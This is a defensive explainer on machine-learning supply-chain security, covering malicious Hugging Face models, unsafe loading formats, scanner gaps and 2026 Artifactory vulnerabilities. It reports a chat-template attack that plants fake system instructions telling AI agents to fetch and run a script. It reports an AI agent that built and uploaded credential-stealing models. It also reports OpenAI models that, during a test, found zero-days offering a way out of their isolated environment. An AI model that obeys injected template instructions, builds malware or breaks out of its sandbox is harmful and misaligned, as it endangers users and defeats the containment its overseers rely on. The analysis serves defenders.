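An attacker can register an account name similar to a trusted one instead of taking over the original. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On May 7 the AI security company HiddenLayer found an imitation named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the imitation worked.

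The attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to run one of two included scripts, `start.bat` or `loader.py`. `loader.py` first printed fake training output. It then called a misleadingly named function, `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which turned off certificate checks, fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it on Windows in a hidden window. After several more steps, the victim's computer downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

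Pinning a commit would not have helped here. It would have fixed the contents of `loader.py`, but the attackers kept the command elsewhere and could change it without touching the model repository. The attack also didn't depend on a dangerous weight format, because the victims ran the script themselves. HiddenLayer found six more model repositories with nearly the same loader under another account. Most were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

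Before Hugging Face removed it, the fake reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The likes are better evidence of this than the downloads, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns. 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits.

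The download count would have been easy to fake. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub counts requests for certain files, by default small ones such as `config.json`, rather than completed downloads of the weights. These include HEAD requests, which retrieve a file's details without transferring the file. A script that sent four such requests a second could have reached 244,000 in 17 hours without downloading any model. The number of victims could be between a handful and many thousands.

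Download counts are hard to interpret even when nobody has faked them. As with PyPI's figures, automated jobs inflate them and internal mirrors reduce them. They also don't separate repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. All-time counts have sometimes fallen, and users comparing the drops in a forum thread titled *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* could not tell whether the cause was a correction or a bug.

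A download count that stays high for months is some evidence that people use a model, but in the first days after a release it shows little more than that somebody sent requests. An engineer looking for Privacy Filter would have done better to follow a link from OpenAI's announcement and check the account name. Publishers can pay Hugging Face for request logs and use them to estimate unique downloaders, but only for their own models, so somebody deciding whether to trust another publisher's model can't consult them.

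## Code that runs when a model is loaded, and what scanners miss

People who fell for the fake Privacy Filter had to start a script themselves, but some other malicious models run their code when a program loads them. Loading means reading the model's files and building a working model in memory. In the law firm's training job, this takes a single line of Python, and any code that runs during loading has the job's access to the case files.

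Code that runs when a model is loaded can come from the weight file, from Python files the author put beside it, or from a library that acts on the contents of a configuration file.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the objects rather than a fixed layout of fields, because the objects can be almost anything. The loader carries out these instructions in order. One instruction puts a number on a stack, and another gathers the top items into a list. The dangerous ones import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the stack.

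Ordinary models also need instructions that call functions during loading. PyTorch saves a tensor (a grid of numbers, such as one layer's weights) as an instruction to call one of PyTorch's own functions with the tensor's size and data. But an unrestricted loader will import any function that Python can find, including functions that start other programs. A malicious file can use one of these to run a command the attacker chose. The command runs before the job has a model to inspect, and the file can still produce a working model afterwards, so the user may notice nothing.

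PyTorch's restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) has been the default since version 2.6. It accepts tensors and simple values such as numbers, and refuses other imports. The drawback is that the user must get the code that defines the model's layers from somewhere else (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). The `transformers` library already includes that code for common designs, but the code for an unusual design may come from the same unknown source as the weights.

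### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle for weights. The first 8 bytes of a file give the length of the header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text format, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 2 bytes each needs 33,554,432 bytes. If it comes first, its header entry should run from position 0 to 33,554,432, which the loader can check by multiplication. The file format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, which removes the route that pickle attacks use.

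A valid safetensors file can still contain harmful weights, such as those of a model retrained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. The format also covers only the weights, and a model's folder contains other files that programs act on.

The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text a language model reads. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores this template inside the model file. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers.

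One attacker, using the name Mir2k, had added a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files. GGUF loaders read only the parts that the header points to, so the models worked normally. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed the templates so that every answer began with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. When a trigger phrase appeared, the other attacker's templates inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

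A safetensors file can't carry a program at its end in this way, because the loader rejects a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly. But safetensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file, so the trick with hidden instructions still works on them.

Mir2k's models had been on the Hub since November 22 and 24, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). A scan that looked only at templates would have passed them until the 26th. A job pinned to an earlier commit would have kept the harmless template, but the Windows program would still have been on its disk. Hugging Face disabled all five models after the report. They had 2,428 downloads in total, though this figure has the same weaknesses as every Hub download count. Düzgün promotes his own scanner in the post, but a figure of five bad repositories in 3.27 million does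 not seem chosen to frighten customers.

### Python files supplied with a model

Some models use layers that `transformers` doesn't include, so their developers supply Python files that define the layers. The library finds these files through the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. DeepSeek published its R1 model with such files. The library should run them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and they then run as ordinary Python with all of the user's permissions.

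*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) searched five platforms for models that run custom code when loaded, using tags and telltale file names. It found 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of the models there, and just over 46,000 across all five platforms. Every model on PyTorch Hub runs such code, because the service is a list of scripts in other people's GitHub repositories.

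The researchers then traced which Python files could run during loading. This cut 128,487 files to 67,009, which they checked with three tools that look for insecure code and one that looks for known malware. The tools raised a great many warnings, but most are weak evidence of danger:

- Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories. Of its warnings, 78% were about `assert` statements, a low-severity matter. Another 10,097 were about hard-coded passwords, and many of those are probably false alarms, since Bandit treats a variable with "token" in its name as a possible secret. In language model code, a token is usually a piece of text.
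- CodeQL flagged 5.2%, and 98% of its alerts concerned a single rule about comparing secrets. The same confusion over tokens may explain many of them.
- Semgrep flagged 4.6%. About two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, which is more worrying, because a model that avoids pickle for its own weights may still come with code that loads a pickle.
- YARA, the malware tool, matched 7% of the repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

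The study therefore shows a lot of careless code and no clear malware. Static tools would also miss code that, like the fake Privacy Filter, downloads its harmful part after it starts.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions about the setting. Some developers believed it only let the library load metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision and thought doing one took care of the other. None of the five platforms ran custom code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

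Hugging Face has closed a similar route for datasets. Its `datasets` library used to run loading scripts that a dataset's author supplied, and version 4.0.0 dropped them in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. An earlier survey of the Hub found nine malicious scripts among more than 176,000 datasets, and 91 malicious models among 705,000. Dropping custom code for models would be harder, because a new model architecture can't run until somebody writes the code for its layers.

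### Settings that become function calls

A configuration file contains only text, but a library may use that text to decide which function to call. In January 2026, Unit 42 reported this problem in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok. All three libraries passed a model's metadata to Hydra, a configuration tool that can import and call whatever function a setting names. An attacker could therefore leave the weights alone, even store them in safetensors, and put the attack in the metadata. The vendors fixed the libraries before Unit 42 published its findings.

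In June 2026 the same kind of flaw turned up in `transformers`. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes research at Pluto showing that one field in `config.json` could run code even with `trust_remote_code=False`. CSO Online (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-4372. Leaving that setting off is still the right choice for the law firm, but it protects the job only as long as the library has no such flaw, so somebody also has to keep the library up to date.

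Digregorio and colleagues compared five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost), then looked for flaws in two formats whose makers advertised safe loading of complete models. Both formats describe the model in JSON. The researchers found six new vulnerabilities, each of which allowed a model file to run arbitrary code.

Three of the flaws were in Keras, which has a `safe_mode` setting. The loader barely checked the layer names it read from a file, so a file could name an ordinary Python function instead of a layer. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own, but the second flaw was that functions inside those modules could turn safe mode off. The third was that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` for files in the older HDF5 format.

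Google's security team declined to treat the third report as a vulnerability, saying that safe mode wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", it told the researchers. The Keras developers still fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

The other three were in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file for the user and loads the file only if the user approves them. In two cases, the list came from different fields from the ones the loader used, so a user could review a harmless name and approve something else. In the third, a function for creating a model's documentation switched to a pickle-based loader without warning. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these flaws.

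| Format or setting | What the file holds | Can it run the author's code? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | Pickle instructions | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | Pickle instructions | The loader blocks it, but the user must supply the model's code |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of calculations, and weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras with safe mode | A JSON description, and weights | The loader should block it, but flaws have let it through |
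| Skops | A JSON description, and weights | Only with the user's approval, but flaws have let it through |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operations | Unlikely, because the set of operations is limited |
| Safetensors | A header and raw numbers | No, though other files in the folder may |

Loaders for more expressive formats have more to check. ONNX and safetensors are safer mainly because they can express less. But ONNX can't represent many scikit-learn models, and scikit-learn recommends it for running models, not for training them.

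The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried about malicious code when a short Keras script used `safe_mode=False`, and only 8 did when it used `safe_mode=True`. For PyTorch, 28 worried about `weights_only=False` and 13 about `weights_only=True`. Turning off either setting lets a file run any code, yet far fewer people worried about the PyTorch version. The names may explain the difference, since only "safe mode" sounds dangerous to turn off. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact proportions are not reliable.

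### How the Hub's scanners work

Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning. It checks every upload with ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and picklescan, which lists the functions a pickle file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. Protect AI and JFrog add their own model scanners, and the Hub shows the most severe result. JFrog sells scanning as well as Artifactory, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about malicious models.

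With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their six attacks, unaltered, several weeks after the flaws became public. They added a plainly malicious Keras model and four harmless ones. The Hub labeled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe". It labeled two, both Skops files, "Safe" and never finished scanning the last. It also labeled two of the four harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained Lambda layers, a Keras feature that can hold custom code but did nothing in these models.

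Eleven hand-picked files can't give a general detection rate, but they help show why the scanners made errors. No scanner supported the Skops format, yet Protect AI's reported "No issue". The Hub turned this into a "Safe" label, which suggests that the file had been checked. In the survey, 39 of the 53 people said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

Scanners also fail when they read a file differently from the program that loads it. JFrog reported one such flaw in picklescan, CVE-2025-10156. PyTorch models are often ZIP archives, which store a checksum for each file inside. If a checksum was wrong, picklescan stopped with an error and didn't examine the contents, but PyTorch could still load the model. Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed this. A scanner should report any file it can't read as unscanned. A company that blocked unscanned models in its own repository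 would have been safe from this flaw even before the fix.

### Lists of bad functions and lists of good ones

Picklescan depends on someone having listed every dangerous function. Python's standard library contains thousands of functions, and machine learning packages add many more. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a USENIX Security paper, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how complete the scanners' lists are. They found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse from a pickle file, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them. They also identified 22 ways in which five common frameworks load a pickle, often from files that don't look like one, and existing scanners missed 19 of the 22.

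PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, instead allows only the functions that genuine models from a given library need. It identifies these functions by analyzing the library's source code, and blocks all others when a user loads a model. In the paper's tests, it rejected every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

PickleBall's 100% and the best scanner's 11% aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues looked for functions that scanners would miss, whereas PickleBall was tested on existing malicious models. Their study also measured missed attacks but not false alarms, so it can't show whether scanners are better than PickleBall at accepting harmless models. Still, there is good reason to expect PickleBall to block attacks more reliably, because a list of bad functions misses a newly discovered dangerous function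 until somebody adds it, while a list of allowed functions already excludes it unless genuine models need it.

The exception matters because an attack on Keras used functions from Keras's own trusted modules. PickleBall acknowledges that attackers could try the same thing with the functions it allows. It also refuses about one harmless model in five. A team that loads a dozen well-known models can deal with the refusals by hand, but refusing a fifth of the harmless pickle files would be a serious problem for a hub with millions of models. This may be why hubs attach warnings to suspicious models and leave most of them available.

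Neither approach helps with Python files supplied alongside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, picklescan and two other model scanners on their collection, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. Because these tools mostly examine weight files, the lack of findings is very weak evidence that the code is safe.

### Malicious models made by an AI agent

In November 2026 an attacker's second attempt on the Hub used this gap. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings on the case. On November 24 a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which was labeled as a version of Meta's Llama model but contained a program that steals credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was ARTEX, an attack tool running on OpenAI's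 GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

The model contained several ways to run malicious code. An `auto_map` entry pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to escape the software that processes templates. Current defaults would have stopped most of this, because PyTorch 2.6 and later does not load the pickle files and `transformers` processes templates in a sandbox. The Python files run only with `trust_remote_code=True`.

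Once running, the program collected passwords and keys from the machine's environment, along with any token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A company that watches for connections to unknown servers might not have noticed, because a machine that loads models has a legitimate reason to contact Hugging Face. The law firm's GPU machine can't reach Hugging Face directly, so the upload would have failed there.

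The program first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine. It published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories that tested how a tokenizer loads. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which contained only configuration and code, with no weights. The Hub showed no warning because there was no pickle file to scan.

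Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent's techniques were all known, and it made a mistake that an experienced attacker would probably have avoided. It was notable for its speed, going from a model with several detectable parts to one that the scanners did not flag within one working day. JFrog has a product to sell, but the agent's leaked records support much of what JFrog reported.

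### Flagged models that stay in use

A correct warning helps only if it reaches the people who load the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them in the code of 5,040 public GitHub repositories and 657 in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. People had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones.

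A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The one that appeared most often is a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. The most common one outside testing, `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, appeared in 449 repositories and had 655,000 downloads. Fine-tuning doesn't normally copy malicious code from parent to child, because saving a model writes a new file from the numbers in memory. But the child can still end up in pickle format, and only 4 of the 24 descendants of `lxyuan/distilbert-student` had moved to safetensors. Whoever did the fine-tuning also had to load the parent first, which could run any malicious code in it.

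The researchers then traced how 1,156 Python files used the flagged names. In most cases, the code passed the name more or less directly to a function that downloads or loads models. Some code first tested a condition, such as whether a cached copy existed. None of the recurring patterns included a digest or signature check.

Nguyen and colleagues counted 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its flaw. That number is probably too high for people with current software, because it includes calls that are now restricted by default. Some are calls to PyTorch's loader that omit `weights_only`, which have used the restricted loader since version 2.6. Another 16 are Keras calls that omit `safe_mode`, which is on by default. But many people use older software. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer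 ones. In 48 other places the code explicitly set `trust_remote_code=True`, which updating the software doesn't change.

For ordinary packages, tools such as `pip-audit` check a project's dependencies against published warnings and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. A program can load a flagged model without any message, because the warning appears only on a web page that the program never opens. A company with its own artifact repository could refuse to deliver models that the Hub has flagged, though this would also block some test models and models with harmless Lambda layers.

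## Vulnerabilities in the repository server

A company that uses its own repository to block flagged models depends on that server to enforce the block. Artifactory is a large program with its own flaws, and JFrog published 43 of them in less than five weeks in summer 2026. An attacker's gain from a flaw depends on which part of the server it affects.

### Login and tokens

The most severe of the 43 vulnerabilities is CVE-2026-82329, with a CVSS score of 9.8. According to MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), anyone who can reach an Artifactory server over the network may be able to gain administrator access without an account. The attack works in the default configuration, and CISA has added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

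An administrator of the law firm's server could read the fine-tuned model, replace packages in the local repository and point a remote repository at a different source. The firm's own list of digests would make pip reject a replaced package, but the firm has no such protection for its models.

JFrog has not explained how the flaw works. It tells customers who can't upgrade quickly to add a second join key, a secret that JFrog's services use to register with one another, so that the server accepts only the customer's own keys. This workaround suggests the flaw is probably in how the server recognizes other services rather than in the login page.

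An attacker needs an ordinary account to exploit CVE-2026-65616. When a user's access token expires, their program can exchange a second token, called a refresh token, for a new one. The server must check the refresh token's signature to confirm that it issued the token and that nobody has altered it. Artifactory checked the signature incorrectly, so a user without administrator rights could obtain an administrator token. OpenCVE's *Potential privilege escalation to JFrog administrator privileges* (2026) lists the severity score as 8.8. Because the server signs the new token itself, stricter signature checks elsewhere in the system would not expose it.

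In CVE-2026-42016, Artifactory checked a token's signature and issuer but not its scope, the list of actions the token permits. Another flaw affected SAML, a standard that lets employees use one company login for many services. Under some conditions, anyone with access to a valid SAML login message could impersonate another employee.

### Permission checks

Many of the flaws let logged-in users do things their accounts didn't allow. In five cases, users without read access to a repository could still read metadata about its packages. Four of these flaws affected Composer (PHP) packages, NuGet (.NET) packages, Puppet modules and container images. JFrog doesn't name a format for the fifth.

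Leaked metadata can give an attacker the internal package names needed for dependency confusion, such as `casetools`, even if the packages themselves stay private.

Other permission flaws let users change metadata. One allowed a low-privileged user to permanently delete protected internal metadata across repositories, which threatens availability. Another let a publisher without delete permission overwrite information about a Docker image's layers.

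The security testing company NetSPI combined two of the 43 flaws with two other bugs to download any artifact from a server without an account. NetSPI's *Stealing the Artifact* explains what each of the two contributed:

- CVE-2026-42018 gave a stranger a token for Artifactory's built-in anonymous user, even if administrators had turned anonymous access off.
- CVE-2026-69107 was in an outdated feature for saving search results. It looked up a file's details, including its digests, without checking whether the user was allowed to read the file.

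NetSPI needed all four bugs on a production server, but only three on a simple test installation. Such an attack on the law firm would let a stranger download a model whose weights may contain passages from its case files. JFrog rates CVE-2026-69107 only as Medium, which may be right for that flaw alone, but severity ratings assess each flaw separately and attackers can combine several.

### Fetching from outside

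A remote repository has to send requests to other servers, so Artifactory must check that each request goes to the source an administrator configured. Six of the 43 flaws were server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which this check failed.

Five of the six vulnerabilities were each in the code for a single repository type: Ansible, Cargo, CocoaPods, Terraform or VCS. VCS repositories fetch source code from version control services. CVE-2026-70551 let anyone who could read a VCS repository replace its configured source with another address.

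An SSRF flaw is more useful to an attacker if the server returns the response. With the Terraform and Cargo flaws, Artifactory did return it, so a user could read web pages that they couldn't reach directly. *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the Cargo flaw a score of 6.5. The sixth flaw was not tied to one format. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), it could expose internal services and cached responses, and its score is also 6.5.

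At the law firm, a contractor could use such a flaw to read an internal web page through Artifactory, including one that has no password because its owners assumed outsiders couldn't reach it. Malicious code on the GPU machine could use the flaw to reach the internet through Artifactory. Malware like the credential stealer that an AI agent uploaded to Hugging Face in November could have fetched further instructions this way, and perhaps sent out case files in small pieces hidden in the addresses it requested.

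CVSS base scores don't account for the layout of a company's network, so the score of 6.5 doesn't reflect this second danger. OpenAI encountered the danger in July 2026 while testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that the models found zero-days in self-hosted Artifactory that could give them internet access. Soon afterwards, it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that at least three of the newly published CVEs named OpenAI researchers as reporters. Two of those were SSRF flaws, but neither OpenAI nor JFrog had yet confirmed that the models had used them.

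### Caching

A flaw in the cache can affect everyone who later requests the same file. The best-documented example is CVE-2024-6915, which Enginsight's *CVE-2024-6915* lists with a score of 9.3. Michael Stepankin of GitHub's security lab found it, and GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* describes how it worked.

The flaw arose because two servers could read the same web address differently. An address, like a file path, can contain an instruction to go up one folder, which some servers follow and others don't. Given a specially built address, Artifactory treated the first part as the name of the file but sent the whole address to the outside source. If the source followed the instructions, it returned a different file, which Artifactory then cached under the name taken from the first part of the address.

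An attacker could therefore publish a malicious package under any name and have Artifactory store it as a popular one. Stepankin demonstrated the flaw by replacing the metadata of the npm package `is-even` with that of `is-odd`. The npm client warned that the names didn't match but still installed the wrong package.

Whether the attack worked depended on the outside source. In Stepankin's tests, npm and Docker's registry followed the instructions, but PyPI and Maven Central didn't. The law firm's Python packages would have been safe from this attack, but any container images its server fetched from Docker's registry might not have been. The flaw affected only servers with at least one remote repository (GitHub Security Lab, 2024).

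CVE-2026-69105 could also let an attacker without an account put untrusted packages in the cache. JFrog hasn't published the details. MITRE's *Potential package cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) gives it a score of 8.1 and shows that the attack needs someone else to act, perhaps by requesting a package. JFrog lists only the 7.161 release series, the newest in its table, as affected. Customers on older series didn't have this flaw, although they had many of the others.

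CVE-2026-66384 is a path traversal flaw that let a user with an account write data outside the folder where Artifactory caches Docker images. The automated summary in Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) suggests that the user could write anywhere the Artifactory program can. If so, an attacker could damage much more than the Docker cache.

Its score is only 5.3, because the attack requires particular conditions and doesn't reveal any data. CISA still added it to the KEV catalog. The references on Intruder's page include OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, so OpenAI's models may have carried out the exploitation that CISA recorded. A company that fixed only flaws scored 7 or higher would have left this one open.

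### False metadata and intact files

Oligo Security found two flaws that let attackers change the package information the server sent to clients without modifying the packages. Infosecurity Magazine summarizes the research.

A client typically takes both a package's download address and its digest from the index. An attacker who can change the index can replace these with the address of their own server and the digest of a malicious file, which will then pass the client's digest check. The package files stored in Artifactory remain unchanged, so comparing them with a backup would not reveal the attack.

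The first flaw, CVE-2026-69106, has a severity score of 8.8. Companies often put another server, called a reverse proxy, in front of Artifactory. The proxy can add a header, a labeled line in the request, to record the address the user originally asked for. Artifactory uses this address to write download links into an index. But Artifactory also accepted the header directly from users, so an attacker could send a false address and get back an index with links to a server of their choice.

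This would have harmed only the attacker if Artifactory hadn't also cached the index. For Helm, the package manager for Kubernetes, it chose the place in the cache by computing a 32-bit number from the address with Java's standard hash function for text. That function reads the text one character at a time and updates a number *h*:

*h* ← 31*h* + *c*

Here *c* is the character's numeric code, and *h* keeps only its lowest 32 bits. Java programs use this function to find entries quickly in a table in memory. Different texts sometimes get the same number. This is harmless in such a table because the program then compares the full texts, but Artifactory relied on the number alone.

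Texts that share a number are easy to find. "Aa" gives 31 × 65 + 97 = 2,112, and "BB" gives 31 × 66 + 66 = 2,112. Replacing one pair with the other anywhere in a longer text leaves its number unchanged. An attacker could use similar arithmetic to build an address that led to their own server but had the same number as the genuine address. Artifactory would then give the attacker's index to later users.

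A 32-bit number would be too short even if the function mixed the characters better. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. With about 77,000 different addresses, there is an even chance that two share a number by accident. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same one.

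The code for npm had a separate guard on its cache, but the guard checked for two other headers, not this one. Oligo also found a related weakness in the settings JFrog recommended for nginx, a common reverse proxy. If the proxy kept its own cache, users could influence the links in an index through another header.

npm users are particularly exposed to false metadata. As JFrog's *Addressing the npm manifest confusion vulnerability* explains, npm packages have a separate metadata record outside the package file, and nobody fully checks one against the other. An attacker who controls the record can declare an extra dependency there without changing the package.

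The law firm's GPU machine would be fairly safe from a redirected download because it can't reach an attacker's server on the internet, so the job would fail. The same index would be more dangerous on a developer's laptop, which can reach that server.

Oligo's second finding, CVE-2026-65922, concerned internal files that Artifactory keeps in folders called `.jfrog/`. The code for each package format reads these files and trusts their contents, which include npm signing keys and Docker and Ansible indexes. Artifactory protected the folders against ordinary uploads, but users could still reach them by copying or moving files or by creating a folder. A user with suitable access to one repository could therefore put false information where the server would trust it.

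Published scores for this flaw differ. Infosecurity Magazine gives 5.4, while MITRE's *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026) gives 7.1. MITRE's record is inconsistent, because its text describes the effect on integrity as low but its score treats it as high. For a flaw like this one, whose effects stay within a single system, version 3.1 of CVSS uses the formula

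score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + *E*

*C*, *I* and *A* are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. *E* measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and is about 2.84 here. The result is rounded up to one decimal place.

With no effect on confidentiality and low effects on integrity and availability, the score is 6.42 × 0.392 + 2.84 = 5.36, or 5.4 after rounding. Changing the integrity effect to high gives 6.42 × 0.657 + 2.84 = 7.06, or 7.1. The two scores therefore differ only because of the integrity rating. The higher score seems more accurate, because someone who can replace a signing key may be able to make false packages look genuine.

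### Package parsing

Repository servers process the contents of packages as well as storing and delivering them. GitHub's article lists unpacking archives, reading package descriptions, working out dependencies, checking for malware and displaying contents to administrators. Each of these tasks gives a malicious package a chance to exploit a mistake in the server's code.

CVE-2026-65617 is an unsafe deserialization flaw, the same kind of weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. It may let a low-privileged user run code in the container of an Artifactory service that handles packages. The container might limit the damage, but JFrog rates the flaw High and warns that it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. In 2022, JFrog fixed another deserialization flaw, CVE-2022-0573, which also let a low-privileged user run code and had a score of 8.8.

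CVE-2026-65921 affected how Artifactory unpacked archives. Each file in an archive has a name, which can include instructions to go up a folder. Artifactory didn't check these names properly, so it could write files from a malicious archive outside the intended folder.

An attacker can sometimes get a package onto the company's server without uploading it there, by publishing it in a public registry and then requesting it through the company's remote repository, which fetches a copy and may start to process it. If the server allows anonymous downloads, the attacker can do this without an account and reach server code that would otherwise be accessible only to logged-in users.

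### Similar flaws in other products

Stepankin also examined Nexus 2, an older generation of Sonatype's product, and Reposilite, an open-source repository server for Java packages. Both served artifacts from the same web address as their administration pages. If an administrator opened a malicious artifact in a browser, a script inside it could act with the administrator's permissions. In Reposilite, the script could also read the administrator's password from the browser's storage.

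Reposilite had a flaw similar to CVE-2026-65921. It unpacked documentation archives without checking the file names, so an archive from a public source could overwrite any file on the server. An attacker could use this to install a plugin and run code, or to replace another package.

Another flaw in Nexus 2, CVE-2024-5082, closely resembles Oligo's second finding. Nexus kept a file of internal settings for each artifact in a hidden folder beside the artifacts. It blocked the folder's usual address but not a second address for the same folder. A user who could upload files could change one setting to make the server treat an artifact as a template and run commands from it. Stepankin also described a way to do this without an account, through an outside source that Nexus used by default, but he didn't test it on live systems.

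JFrog and Sonatype therefore made much the same design choice. They stored files the server trusts alongside files that users can upload, but did not block every way for users to reach the trusted files. Moving the trusted files to a separate database would remove this risk, though the server would still need to protect the database.

Nexus 3, which replaced Nexus 2, has had serious flaws too. CVE-2024-4956, a path traversal flaw, let anyone who could reach the server read files from it without logging in. Switching vendors therefore wouldn't have spared a company these kinds of problems, though these examples aren't enough to tell whether Nexus or Artifactory is safer today.

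### Why many formats mean more flaws

Artifactory needs separate code for each package format because each format has its own index, address structure and rules for what a client may request. Of the 43 advisories, 11 refer to a particular format, and together they cover ten different formats.

Four of the metadata leaks violated the same permission rule, that a user who can't read a repository shouldn't see its metadata. The rule failed separately for Composer, NuGet, Puppet and container images, which suggests that each format's code did its own check. If so, fixing one leak doesn't fix the other three, and a developer who adds a new format has to remember every check that the older formats needed.

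A company isn't necessarily exposed to all of these flaws. The Cargo flaw required read access to a remote Cargo repository, so a server without one was safe from it. But companies often share one server among many teams. If the law firm's website developers added a remote Cargo repository, malicious code on the GPU machine could use it to reach the internet, provided the job's token could read that repository.

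Running a separate server for each format would limit the spread of some of these problems, but the company would then have several login systems to maintain and several products to update. A small firm is probably safer with one promptly updated server than with several neglected ones.

None of the 43 advisories mentions the code for PyPI or Hugging Face repositories, the two kinds that the law firm's job uses. This code may be sound, or researchers may have paid less attention to it. Flaws in the parts all formats share, such as login, would still affect the job.

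### Why 43 advisories appeared in five weeks

JFrog's table listed 20 Artifactory flaws from December 2021 to January 2026, a period of about four years. It then added 43 between July 27 and August 28, 2026. Sorted by the type of weakness JFrog assigned, they are:

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Rated High or Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and privileges | 18 | 6 |
| Login, signatures and sessions | 8 | 6 |
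| SSRF | 6 | 1 |
| Path traversal | 4 | 1 |
| Exposed secrets | 3 | 1 |
| Deserialization | 2 | 1 |
| Cache poisoning | 2 | 2 |

According to JFrog's version lists, 36 of the 43 flaws affected releases older than the 7.146 series. Most of the flaws had therefore existed unnoticed since before that series, so the increase doesn't mean that Artifactory suddenly became less secure.

More people were looking for flaws in 2026, or at least looking harder. OpenAI accounts for the largest known share of the findings. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the notes for a July release. At least three more followed in August, including CVE-2026-69105. Lutra Security's *Repository readers may access content outside configured upstream paths* (2026) credits the second to an OpenAI researcher, and its *Integration credential holders may impersonate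 users in JFrog Access* (2026) credits the third to OpenAI itself. JFrog fixed these three in later releases, so they can't be among Willison's eight. Oligo and NetSPI found two flaws each, so the three organizations together account for at least 15 of the 43.

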